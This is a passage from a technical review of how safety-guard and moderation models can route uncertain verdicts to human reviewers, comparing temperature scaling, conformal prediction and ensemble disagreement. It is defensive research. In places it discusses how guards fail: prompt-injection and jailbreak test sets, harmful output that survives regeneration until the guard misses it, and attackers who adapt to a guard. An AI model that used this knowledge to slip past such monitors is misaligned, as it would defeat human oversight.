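After scaling, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo differ by only one point of ECE. For a review team, they are very different. Sending the least confident fifth of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts to reviewers would catch 57% of its errors, and sending half would catch 84%. For OLMo, the figures are 28% and 62%, when random selection would catch 20% and 50%. OLMo's low ECE before scaling gave no hint of this. (Hu treats the Qwen2.5-32B results as indicative only, because it ran once and with a mix of numerical precisions.)

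Llama-3.1-8B shows the limits of a single temperature most clearly. It flagged 85% of harmless items, and its ECE was still 11.8% after scaling. Dividing its log-odds by 9 lowered its confidence in those flags but could not remove any of them.

Calibration does guarantee some middle band for a model this inaccurate. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, A. Since confidence is never below 0.5, the share of cases with a confidence under 0.9 must be at least

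$$\frac{0.9 - A}{0.9 - 0.5}$$

The middle band must hold at least 39% of all items at Mistral's accuracy of 74.5%, and at least 91% at Llama-3.1-8B's 53.6%. This minimum depends on the model's error rate, regardless of how many cases reviewers can handle. For a guard that is right on 99.5% of ordinary traffic, the formula does not guarantee any middle band.

Hu also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, these ratings had a lower ECE than the unscaled token probabilities but a worse AURC. OLMo's stated confidence had an ECE of 4.0%, compared with 12.7% for its token probabilities over all items, but an AURC of 0.305, compared with 0.246. An operator who chose between the two by ECE would have picked the worse one for review. Stated ratings are still useful when a provider hides token probabilities, which leaves no log-odds to scale, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4-mini,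 one of three further models that Hu ran for reference.

Unlike scaling, retraining can change the order of cases. Another reference model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, had an AURC of 0.121, compared with 0.300 for the original. A temperature fitted with one version of a prompt may also be wrong for another. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral acts to missing 2%, while its false alarms on that dataset rose from 3% to 73%.

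Hu compared the general-purpose models with four guards on six of the datasets, leaving out the one about immoral acts because content-safety policies don't cover it.

| | False alarms | Missed harm | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 0.094 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | 0.174 |
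| Aegis-Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 0.083 |

WildGuard and Aegis-Guard had an advantage, since their training data overlap with the datasets named after them. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. Its confidence scores also separated its errors from its correct answers less well than the average general-purpose model's did, despite its lower expected calibration error (ECE).

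Hu fitted temperatures only for the general-purpose models, so the study does not show how far scaling would lower the guards' ECE. The guards' AURC would be the same at any temperature. An operator who wants reviewers to find more of ShieldGemma's errors needs a score that better ranks its decisions by likelihood of error, from another guard or an additional signal.

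## Can conformal prediction set review tiers with guaranteed error rates?

Conformal prediction can set thresholds with guaranteed error rates. It compares each new score with the scores that the same guard gave to labelled messages, and sets thresholds so that, say, no more than 1% of harmless messages land in the blocking tier. Temperature scaling can make a guard's probabilities more accurate, but it gives no such guarantee. The conformal guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated guard, provided that new messages resemble the labelled ones. The tiers may still be useless, because a saturated guard can meet the guarantee by blocking nothing or by sending almost everything to review.

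### From a score to a rank

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which keeps its calibration data separate from the training data. An operator who wants to limit wrongful blocking would apply it in four steps:

1. Freeze the guard, including its prompt and any processing of its scores.
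2. Score n fresh messages that people have confirmed as harmless. These are the calibration messages.
3. For each new message, count the calibration messages that score at least as high, and turn the count into a p-value.
4. Choose the action from the p-value.

With s(x) for the new message's score and s_i for the calibration scores, the p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

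If four of 999 calibration messages score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005.

If the new message is harmless and exchangeable with the calibration messages, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its p-value is 0.01 or lower only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1000, or 1%. The formula counts tied calibration messages as ranking higher, which can only raise the p-value, so the rate stays at or below 1%.

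This argument holds even if the guard is inaccurate. A guard that gave random scores would also keep 99% of harmless messages out of a 1% tier, along with 99% of the harmful ones. Applying temperature scaling first doesn't change which messages fall in the tier, because only the order of the scores matters.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses p-values to sort incoming email into four tiers. Each tier's error-rate limit covers that tier and all stricter ones.

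| p-value | Action | Most legitimate emails that can get this far |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.10 | clear automatically | no limit |
| above 0.01, up to 0.10 | analyst review | 10% |
| above 0.005, up to 0.01 | specialist review | 1% |
| 0.005 or below | automatic, reversible block | 0.5% |

These limits would not suit the service in the first section, which handles 99,000 harmless messages a day and can review 2,000 messages, because up to 9,900 harmless messages a day could leave the automatic tier. A p-value limit of 0.015 would lower that maximum to about 1,485 and leave some room in the queue for harmful messages.

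A p-value is not the probability that a message is harmless. On the same traffic, a 1% tier could contain 990 harmless messages. The guarantee holds whether the guard also puts 600 of the day's 1,000 harmful messages there, which makes 38% of the tier harmful, or only 100, which makes 9% of it harmful.

### One label, both or neither

The procedure so far limits wrongful blocking. To limit missed harm as well, the operator also needs calibration messages that people have confirmed as harmful. A second p-value then measures how unusually low the new score is for a harmful message:

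$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{harmful } i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n_{\text{harmful}}+1}$$

The p-value from the harmless messages is called p_safe. The method keeps each label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error rate ε, which gives four possible sets.

| Set | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| {safe} | the score is unusually low for a harmful message | allow |
| {unsafe} | the score is unusually high for a harmless message | block |
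| {safe, unsafe} | the score is ordinary for both | review |
| empty | the score is unusual for both | review |

This version is called label-conditional because it calibrates each class separately. At most a share ε of harmful messages lose the label "unsafe", and the same limit applies to harmless messages losing the label "safe". Neither limit depends on how common harm is, so an operator can calibrate on a balanced sample and use the thresholds on traffic that is 1% harmful. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the method to the actions of AI agents and relies on this property to limit missed attacks.

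An accurate guard produces empty sets whenever the operator tolerates a higher error rate than the guard's own. For example, the guard from the discussion of Platt scaling has log-odds that average 12 for harmful messages and −12 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 8. With a cutoff at 0, it gets 6.7% of each class wrong.

| Target ε | "Safe" drops out above | "Unsafe" drops out below | Set between the two limits | Share of each class between them |
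|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | −6.6 | both labels | 24% |
| 6.7% | 0 | 0 | (no gap) | 0% |
| 10% | −1.7 | 1.7 | empty | 5.7% |

To meet a 1% error target, the method has to keep both labels for many messages. At a 10% target, the two limits cross, and messages between them get neither label.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, explain this with an identity. An empty set always counts as an error, because it leaves out the true label, and a set with both labels never does. For the exact version of the method, which breaks ties at random, it follows that

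$$\varepsilon = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{error} \mid \text{single label})\,P(\text{single label})$$

In the last row of the table, 5.7% of each class gets an empty set and 4.3% gets the wrong label, for a total error rate of 10%. If a guard rarely gives a wrong label, the rest of the errors must be empty sets.

The target can therefore mislead an operator who sends empty sets to reviewers. For this guard, targets of 10% and 4.3% produce the same review band, from −1.7 to 1.7. With either target, 4.3% of each class gets the wrong automatic decision. The 4.3% target is the better one to use because it matches that error rate.

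Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that a case is novel and resembles neither class. This doesn't work when each message has only one score, because the empty sets then lie in the middle of the scale. A completely unfamiliar message that the guard scores at 0.9999 still gets the single label "unsafe".

### Tied scores

Saturation shows up in the p-values as ties. If 30 of 999 harmless calibration messages score exactly 1.000, no new message can score higher, so the smallest possible p-value is

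$$\frac{1 + 30}{999 + 1} = 0.031$$

The guarantee holds for a tier with a 1% error limit because no message can enter it, however dangerous. An operator who wants any automatic blocking has to accept a limit of 3.1%, and then all the messages that score 1.000 enter together. Ranking those messages by log-odds helps only if rounding caused the ties.

Saturation adds more review work at the low end of the scale. In the first section's workload example, the saturated guard put 98,350 messages in its bottom group, including 250 of the day's 1,000 harmful ones. If it is calibrated on 1,000 harmful messages with the same spread of scores, and all scores in that group are tied, each message in the group gets a p_unsafe of 251/1001, or 0.25. At any target below 25%, all 98,350 messages keep both labels and go to review, so conformal prediction makes the saturation obvious but doesn't fix it. The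 well-spread guard scored only 40 harmful messages below 0.05, so at a 5% target the service could allow all 96,600 messages in that range.

Random tie-breaking can fill an empty tier. If G calibration messages score higher than the new one and E score the same, the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{G + U(E+1)}{n+1}$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. For a message that scores 1.000 in the example, p is 0.031U, so it enters the 1% tier about 32% of the time. The 1% limit still holds for harmless messages. But chance now decides which of the top-scoring messages the service blocks, and a user could resend a blocked message unchanged and succeed two times in three. Computing U from a secret code and the message text would give exact copies the same result. A changed comma would still mean a new draw.

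Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, say that choosing how to turn probabilities into conformal scores is the most important decision in applying the method. A popular choice, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one. With saturated probabilities, a confident correct answer gets a total of perhaps 0.9999 and a confident wrong one gets 1, so the totals barely separate right from wrong.

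*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows the result for four-option questions, using the pooled probabilities of four language models. Under its policy, the system acted on sets with a single answer and sent all others to a person. With adaptive prediction sets, the threshold reached 0.9997, the average set held 4.0 of the 4 options, and the system acted alone on 4.5% of questions. With a simpler score based only on the true answer's probability, it acted alone on 44.6%.

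Training a better score can also help. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) trained scores to make the sets small. At the same 95% coverage, these scores produced smaller sets on average than the models' raw outputs did. The improvement came from new information in the score, which the conformal step then used.

### ConformalGuard's test on email

Bista and colleagues ran the most direct test of conformal tiers on saturated and coarse scores, though for email screening rather than chatbot moderation. They labelled 39,935 emails from four public sources as legitimate or unwanted. Of the unwanted emails, 71.3% were spam and the rest were phishing. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested on 7,991 other emails, about half of them legitimate.

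Three models scored the emails. BERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on the training emails, produced 1,176 distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o received only a prompt asking for a probability of phishing. Claude produced 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o produced 10. For each model, the team aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and compared a conformal threshold with three thresholds chosen on a separate validation set.

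| Model | Threshold | Unwanted emails caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | raw scores | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| BERT | after temperature scaling | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| BERT | after isotonic regression | 99.7% | 1.3% |
| BERT | conformal | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | raw, temperature or isotonic | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | conformal | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | raw, temperature or isotonic | 88.7% | 1.5% |
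| GPT-4o | conformal | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three models. For Claude and GPT-4o, the three other methods gave identical results because none of them can separate emails with the same score. Conformal prediction can't either, so it moved the threshold up to the next distinct score. For GPT-4o, this meant missing almost a third of the unwanted emails while using only a tenth of the permitted false positives. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o's scores for this purpose.

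Conformal prediction's advantage for Claude may come partly from a weak comparison. If 4% of legitimate emails reach a threshold, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should reach it too, and counting them would have ruled that threshold out. A more likely explanation than chance is that the comparison methods took the 99th percentile of the validation scores and flagged every email tied with it. A plain threshold that handled ties correctly might have done about as well as conformal prediction, though without the guarantee.

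The team also reported results at other targets, and we can use them to calculate how emails would be divided among the four tiers. Each cell gives the share of unwanted emails, then the share of legitimate ones.

| Tier | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99.2% / 0.3% | 72.9% / 0.2% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| Specialist review | 0.3% / 0.3% | 14.6% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Analyst review | 0.5% / 9.1% | 9.5% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 6.6% |
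| Cleared | 0% / 90.3% | 3.0% / 94.0% | 4.7% / 93.3% |

GPT-4o's specialist tier is empty because no distinct score falls within its limits. In 10,000 emails of which 2% are unwanted, analysts using BERT would read about 890 legitimate emails to find one unwanted email. With GPT-4o, they would find about 78 among roughly 725. The guarantee limits how many legitimate emails reach a tier, but it doesn't ensure that the tier contains enough unwanted emails to be worth reviewing. An operator with a model as accurate as BERT should shrink the analyst tier or drop it.

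At the same 2% rate, the conformal threshold for BERT cut false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. BERT's raw threshold had already met the 1% target, so the reduction came only from a slightly stricter threshold.

Random tie-breaking raised GPT-4o's catch rate from 56.4% to 80.0%, with an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. However, 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random number, and two runs with different random numbers disagreed on 7.0% of the emails. Tie-breaking raised Claude's catch rate by less than a percentage point and changed nothing for BERT, which had few ties.

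Averaging several runs worked better, because it added information. The team sampled GPT-4o's answers with some randomness and averaged three scores for each email.

| GPT-4o scores | Distinct values | Caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run without randomness | 10 | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| One random run | 33 | 28.5% | 0.49% |
| Average of three random runs | 105 | 73.2% | 0.51% |

A single random run produced three times as many distinct values as the run without randomness but caught half as many unwanted emails, so more distinct values don't guarantee better detection. The extra values were partly noise, some of which averaging removed. The gain from 56.4% to 73.2% may overstate the improvement in ranking, because the averaged scores came closer to the false-positive limit. Three runs cost about three times as much as one, and the operator has to settle on the averaging procedure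 before calibrating.

Bista and colleagues then calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on another. BERT's false-positive rate rose to 2.1% when they calibrated on emails from the company Enron and tested on the SpamAssassin collection. GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7% in the other direction, while Claude's stayed below 1% in both. In theory, the false-positive rate can exceed the 1% limit by at most the statistical distance between the two kinds of email. But a simple classifier could identify an email's source 97.7% of the time, so that distance is probably close to 1, which would make the theoretical bound nearly useless. Weighted and adaptive conformal methods are designed to restore the guarantee after such a change.

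None of the three models was a language model fine-tuned as a guard, and Claude and GPT-4o wrote their probabilities out as numbers. The results on ties therefore apply most directly to prompted models and to services that return only rounded scores.

### What the guarantee averages over

A guard with a 1% false-positive rate over all harmless messages can have a much higher rate for some groups of messages. If 90% of harmless messages are in English and the guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it can block 5.5% of the harmless messages in other languages and still average 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating separately for each group. That works for any group the operator can identify from the input, such as messages in a particular language, but each group needs its own calibration messages. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual input without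 further assumptions about the data.

Harm categories raise the same issue. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* considers an AI agent that sends emails or payments. Untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never determine the recipient or the payment account. The average error rate across all fields can stay within its limit while the rare, dangerous fields exceed theirs, so the paper's method gives each type of field its own threshold and error budget.

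The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Each operator has only one, and its sampling error stays in the thresholds until the next calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this variation implies that, with 999 harmless messages and a 1% target, the true false-positive rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.6%, and will exceed 1% for 46% of calibration sets. An operator who wants to be at least 90% sure of staying within 1% should block only at p-values of 0.006 or below. In the email study, BERT's false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every calibration size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 calibration emails to 0.2 with 1,000. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000.

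The guaranteed limits apply to the error rate among harmless messages or among harmful ones, but a review team usually wants to know the error rate among the decisions the system made automatically. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show how to estimate that rate for all single-label sets together by counting the empty and single-label sets in unlabelled traffic. They can't estimate it separately for each true class, because without labels nobody knows how many of the empty sets belong to each class.

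### Controlling other kinds of loss

Conformal risk control extends the method from right-or-wrong errors to losses of any size. The operator defines a loss between 0 and B for each message and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. The loss must never increase with caution. With R̂(λ) for the average loss on n calibration messages, Angelopoulos and Bates choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

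$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}$$

The expected loss on a new message is then at most α. If an operator only wants to limit the share of harmful messages missed, the rule gives the same result as the label-conditional p-value. With 1,000 harmful calibration messages and a 5% target, both allow 49 misses. The rule becomes useful when some misses matter more than others. An operator could count a missed bomb recipe as 1 and a missed insult as 0.1, and limit the average loss.

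Controlling the error rate among automatic decisions needs a different procedure, because that rate can rise or fall as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and Bates start with the most confident verdicts and lower the confidence threshold step by step. At each step they calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate above the threshold, stopping before it exceeds the target. To be 90% sure of an error rate below 1%, an operator needs at least 230 verdicts above the threshold with no mistakes. If 12% of a saturated guard's verdicts at full confidence are wrong, no threshold can meet a 5% target, so the procedure will not certify one.

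The same limit has appeared when language models do other tasks. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that the method certified no configuration on a set of factual questions where the average error was 80%, even when the target allowed 20% error. On output in JSON, a structured data format, there were almost no errors, and the method certified it without withholding any answers.

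### Applications to guard models

Few studies apply conformal methods to content moderation, and none of those discussed here tests a complete set of review tiers on a guard model. The closest is a short example in Angelopoulos and Bates, who calibrated a toxicity classifier on harmless comments from Wikipedia discussion pages in several languages. With false positives limited to 10% of harmless comments, the classifier flagged 70% of toxic ones. At these rates, most flags would be false alarms on a service with little toxic content.

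*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses guards to limit the risk of a chatbot's output. A guard checks the response after each completed claim, and the system deletes any claim that looks too risky and generates another. A conformal calculation then gives an upper limit on the risk of the finished response. In tests with prompts designed to defeat safety training, every certified configuration stayed below its limit of 0.10.

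But the risk in that calculation is one minus the guard's own probability for "safe", usually from Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma, so a harmful response that the guard confidently scores as safe adds almost nothing to it. Such misses are not rare, since ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items in Safety-Flag's comparison. The system also regenerates each response until the guard passes it, so the harmful text that remains is the text the guard can't detect. The certificate therefore limits how often the guard will flag a response, and it would need human labels to limit harm.

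Many hosted models return only a verdict, with no score to threshold, so Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, vary the instructions instead. One of their two procedures generates 20 candidate prompts, measures how many labelled attacks each one misses, and keeps those whose upper confidence limit on the miss rate is below the target. It then picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. The other procedure uses the results to write better prompts, and limits the information it takes from the calibration data so that the guarantee still holds.

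On two datasets of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model), every certified prompt stayed within its target on new test cases. The adaptive search certified a prompt in all twelve settings, while choosing from a fixed set of 20 prompts failed to certify any in four of them. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge on the harder dataset, the adaptive search gave these results.

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless requests allowed |
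|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

The targets are loose for a safety system, and stricter ones need much more data. With 20 candidate prompts and an overall confidence of 90%, a prompt must catch all of 51 labelled attacks to be certified for a miss rate of at most 10%, and all of 528 for at most 1%. The guarantee holds only if future attacks come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover people who adapt to the guard. Conformal methods designed for such attackers need further assumptions about what an attacker can change. A certified prompt sorts requests only into "allow" and "block", so an operator who wanted a review tier would need another signal to identify doubtful requests.

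## Does disagreement within an ensemble identify the cases that need review?

An ensemble combines several models, or several runs of one model. When its members disagree about a message, at least one of them is wrong, which is a good reason to have a person review it. Checking for disagreement catches many errors, but it misses those that all members make, and language models often make the same errors.

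Unlike temperature scaling, an ensemble can change the order of cases. Suppose one guard scores message A at 0.97 and message B at 0.99. Four more guards all score A at 0.97, but two score B at 0.99 and two score it at 0.05. The average scores are 0.97 for A and 0.61 for B, so B goes to review. The four added scores contain information that the first guard's score did not.

### Kinds of ensemble

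The classic version is the deep ensemble, in which a developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a way to measure uncertainty.

Training several complete language models is expensive, so developers often train several low-rank adapters on one model instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) gives the usual formula. Member m keeps the original weights W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

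$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

With rank-8 adapters on a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, each ensemble member adds about 65,000 parameters to the 16.8 million it shares with the others.

Dropout at run time needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes each pass slightly different. Repeated sampling also uses one model, but draws several written answers from it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures these sources of variation separately, using repeated answers for uncertainty from the sampling itself and five adapters with different random seeds for uncertainty in what the model has learned.

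Running a classifier several times helps only if its scores vary between runs. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) ran a cheap commercial classifier five times on the same comments, and the scores for a comment had a standard deviation of only 0.009. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o helped in the email study, where the runs varied more.

The last kind is a panel of different guards, or of one model under different instructions.

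### Six possible averages

Suppose five guards are so saturated that each gives only 0 or 1. Their average can take six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Four of these fall in a review band from 0.10 to 0.90, so the band can catch cases again. But it distinguishes only two degrees of doubt, a 3–2 split and a 4–1 split. If there are more 3–2 splits than reviewers can handle, the operator can't use the votes to choose among them.

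The number of errors in the band depends on whether the guards make the same mistakes. The table compares three invented cases in which each guard is wrong on 10% of 100,000 messages. In the last two columns, the errors of any two guards have a correlation of 0.375. The middle column assumes that messages vary smoothly in difficulty, with error rates following a beta distribution. The last column assumes that all five guards misjudge the same 4% of messages and otherwise err independently.

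| | Independent errors | Varying difficulty | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards disagree | 40,950 | 23,330 | 26,480 |
| Majority verdict is wrong | 856 | 7,278 | 4,213 |
| All five are wrong | 1 | 1,290 | 4,000 |
| Share of majority errors with no disagreement | 0.1% | 18% | 95% |

When the guards err independently, reviewing every disagreement catches nearly all of the ensemble's errors, but it sends 41% of the traffic to review because at least one of the five guards often differs from the rest. Reviewing only the 3–2 splits would cut that to 8,100 messages and still catch 810 of the 856 errors. In the middle column, the same rule would catch only half of the errors.

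Errors that every member makes get an average score of exactly 0 or 1, which is outside any review band. The last two columns also show that an operator can't work out from a correlation alone how many errors disagreement will miss, and has to count the unanimous errors on labelled messages.

If the guards' log-odds are available, the operator can average either those or the scores, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose three guards give a message log-odds of 12 and two give it −4. Averaging the scores gives 0.61, which leads to review. Averaging the log-odds gives 5.6, or a score of 0.996, which leads to an automatic block. Log-odds are better used to order messages with the same split among the guards.

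### Ambiguous and unfamiliar messages

Ensemble members can disagree because a message is ambiguous under the policy, or because it is unlike anything in their training data. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, call the first data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. More training data can reduce only model uncertainty.

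A standard formula tries to separate the two. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a score p and is highest at 0.5:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the average score then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the M members and represents ambiguity. The second part, I, is the mutual information between the verdict and the choice of member. It represents unfamiliarity and is 0 when all members give the same score.

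| Scores of five members | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*JUCAL* (2026) describes the first and third patterns as fundamentally different reasons to be uncertain. But saturated members can't produce the first pattern, because their own entropy is always 0. The formula therefore counts every disagreement as unfamiliarity, even over a joke that has divided human annotators. Mutual information then depends only on the vote count. If all five members are confidently wrong, both parts are 0.

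The split also depends on the method. On the same images of skin lesions, *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) attributed 16% to 24% of the entropy to model uncertainty with a deep ensemble and 39% to 43% with run-time dropout. A third method, which drops individual connections, gave about 3%, so these figures are probably not properties of the images.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) object more broadly that the formula uses only the output probabilities, which cannot show whether members disagree because of competing values, missing context, sensitivity to the prompt or chance.

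### Ten classifiers instead of one

Kivlichan and colleagues' study is still one of the most direct tests of uncertainty in moderation, although it predates guards built from large language models. They fine-tuned BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. The simulated moderators never made mistakes and could check between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

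The study's accounting is useful for any review system. If reviewers check a share α of the cases, and a share RE of those would otherwise have been wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy with review} = \text{accuracy without review} + \alpha \times \text{RE}$$

Checking 5% of cases and finding errors in 40% of them adds two percentage points to accuracy. A better uncertainty signal can raise the 40% figure, which is the review efficiency (RE).

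Choosing the comments with scores closest to 0.5 for review gave a better combined system than choosing those with the highest toxicity scores. On Wikipedia comments, the method of choosing mattered more than any change of model. Using ten models made little difference to how well uncertainty ranked the errors. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding wrong verdicts, where higher is better.

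| | Wikipedia comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| One BERT | 0.4053 | 0.3581 |
| One BERT, ten dropout passes | 0.4020 | 0.3707 |
| Ten separately trained BERTs | 0.4045 | 0.3484 |

On Wikipedia comments, the ten BERTs had only a slightly higher AUROC than one BERT (0.9245 against 0.9230). The ensemble improved the combined system slightly, mainly because it classified comments slightly better. The ten copies' disagreement probably added so little because they had the same design and training data.

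### Adapters on one language model

Adapter ensembles might do worse, because their members also share most of their weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes adapter ensembles of reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. None of the adapter studies discussed here tests a safety classifier, so the evidence on diversity comes from other tasks.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), language models branched from one partly trained parent differed less from each other than models trained from independent seeds, and their combined predictions were worse. *ST-LoRA* (2026) found the same lack of diversity among adapters in an image task. Varying the training images brought the adapters close to fully trained ensemble members.

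*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), on models that predict brain activity, gives the limit that shared errors impose. If each of n members has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their predictions has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

At a correlation of 0.8, five members still leave 84% of the variance, and no number of members can bring it below 80%. In that study, changing the seed, the rank or the subset of training data added little diversity, and changing the model architecture added more. In *POETS* (2026), however, raising the rank from 16 to 256 and giving each member a differently weighted sample of the data did increase diversity. A developer who trains five adapters that differ only in their seed should check how often they disagree before relying on them.

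More passes through a model don't guarantee better-calibrated probabilities. On some question sets, one pass of *C-LoRA* (2025), an adapter designed to estimate uncertainty, was better calibrated than ten samples from another method.

### Panels of different models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether models from different companies are more likely to make different mistakes, using nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared each verdict with the majority of 100 human annotators.

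The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and φ̄ the average correlation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At this correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

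Disagreement still helped identify errors. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. On the 681 items where they split, the panel's verdict was wrong about 37% of the time. Sending every split to review would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have meant reviewing 68% of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer splits.

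Other panels show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Better guards could therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors could go unnoticed because the guards agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

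*AURA-Eval* (2026) used five language models to judge the safety of AI agents' behaviour. The models were unanimous on 86 of 243 cases, so a rule that sent a case to a person whenever the models disagreed would have referred 65% of the cases. The most accurate three-model panels used models from three different vendors, so diversity helped somewhat. But Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that developers who stack safeguards usually assume, without measuring, that the safeguards fail on different inputs.

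The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that guards follow inconsistent policies, especially for prompts. When a strict guard and a permissive one on the same panel disagree, the split may not indicate whether the message breaks the operator's own rules.

A second model can also judge the guard's verdict instead of casting its own vote. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this in *CorrectGuard* on three guards and 13 datasets, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The best ranking for each guard reduced AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. These are large gains, but the remaining error rates are still high for automatic decisions.

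Some of the improvement in that study came from using a stronger model. With ten labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts as right or wrong, while only 58% of the verdicts were right. Because there are only two labels, identifying a wrong verdict also identifies the correct label, so an operator who could afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message might use it as the guard instead. For Qwen3Guard, the same method did better than trusting every verdict on only six of the 13 datasets.

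Disagreement also can't reveal a dangerous case that every member classifies as normal. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) added a separate check for these cases to a two-agent triage system, flagging them if the entropy was above a small threshold. The check caught all the dangerous cases that both agents had classified as normal. But it wouldn't work with fully saturated members, because the entropy would be 0.

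### Human disagreement and costly errors

Some operators want reviewers to see the messages that people would disagree about, which are not always the ones that a guard gets wrong. Wawer and Chudziak gave GPT-5.4-Nano five sets of instructions, emphasising harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. They tested how well the resulting signals identified the quarter of 1,000 hate-speech comments on which human annotators disagreed most. An AUROC of 0.50 would mean that a signal did no better than chance.

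| Signal | AUROC |
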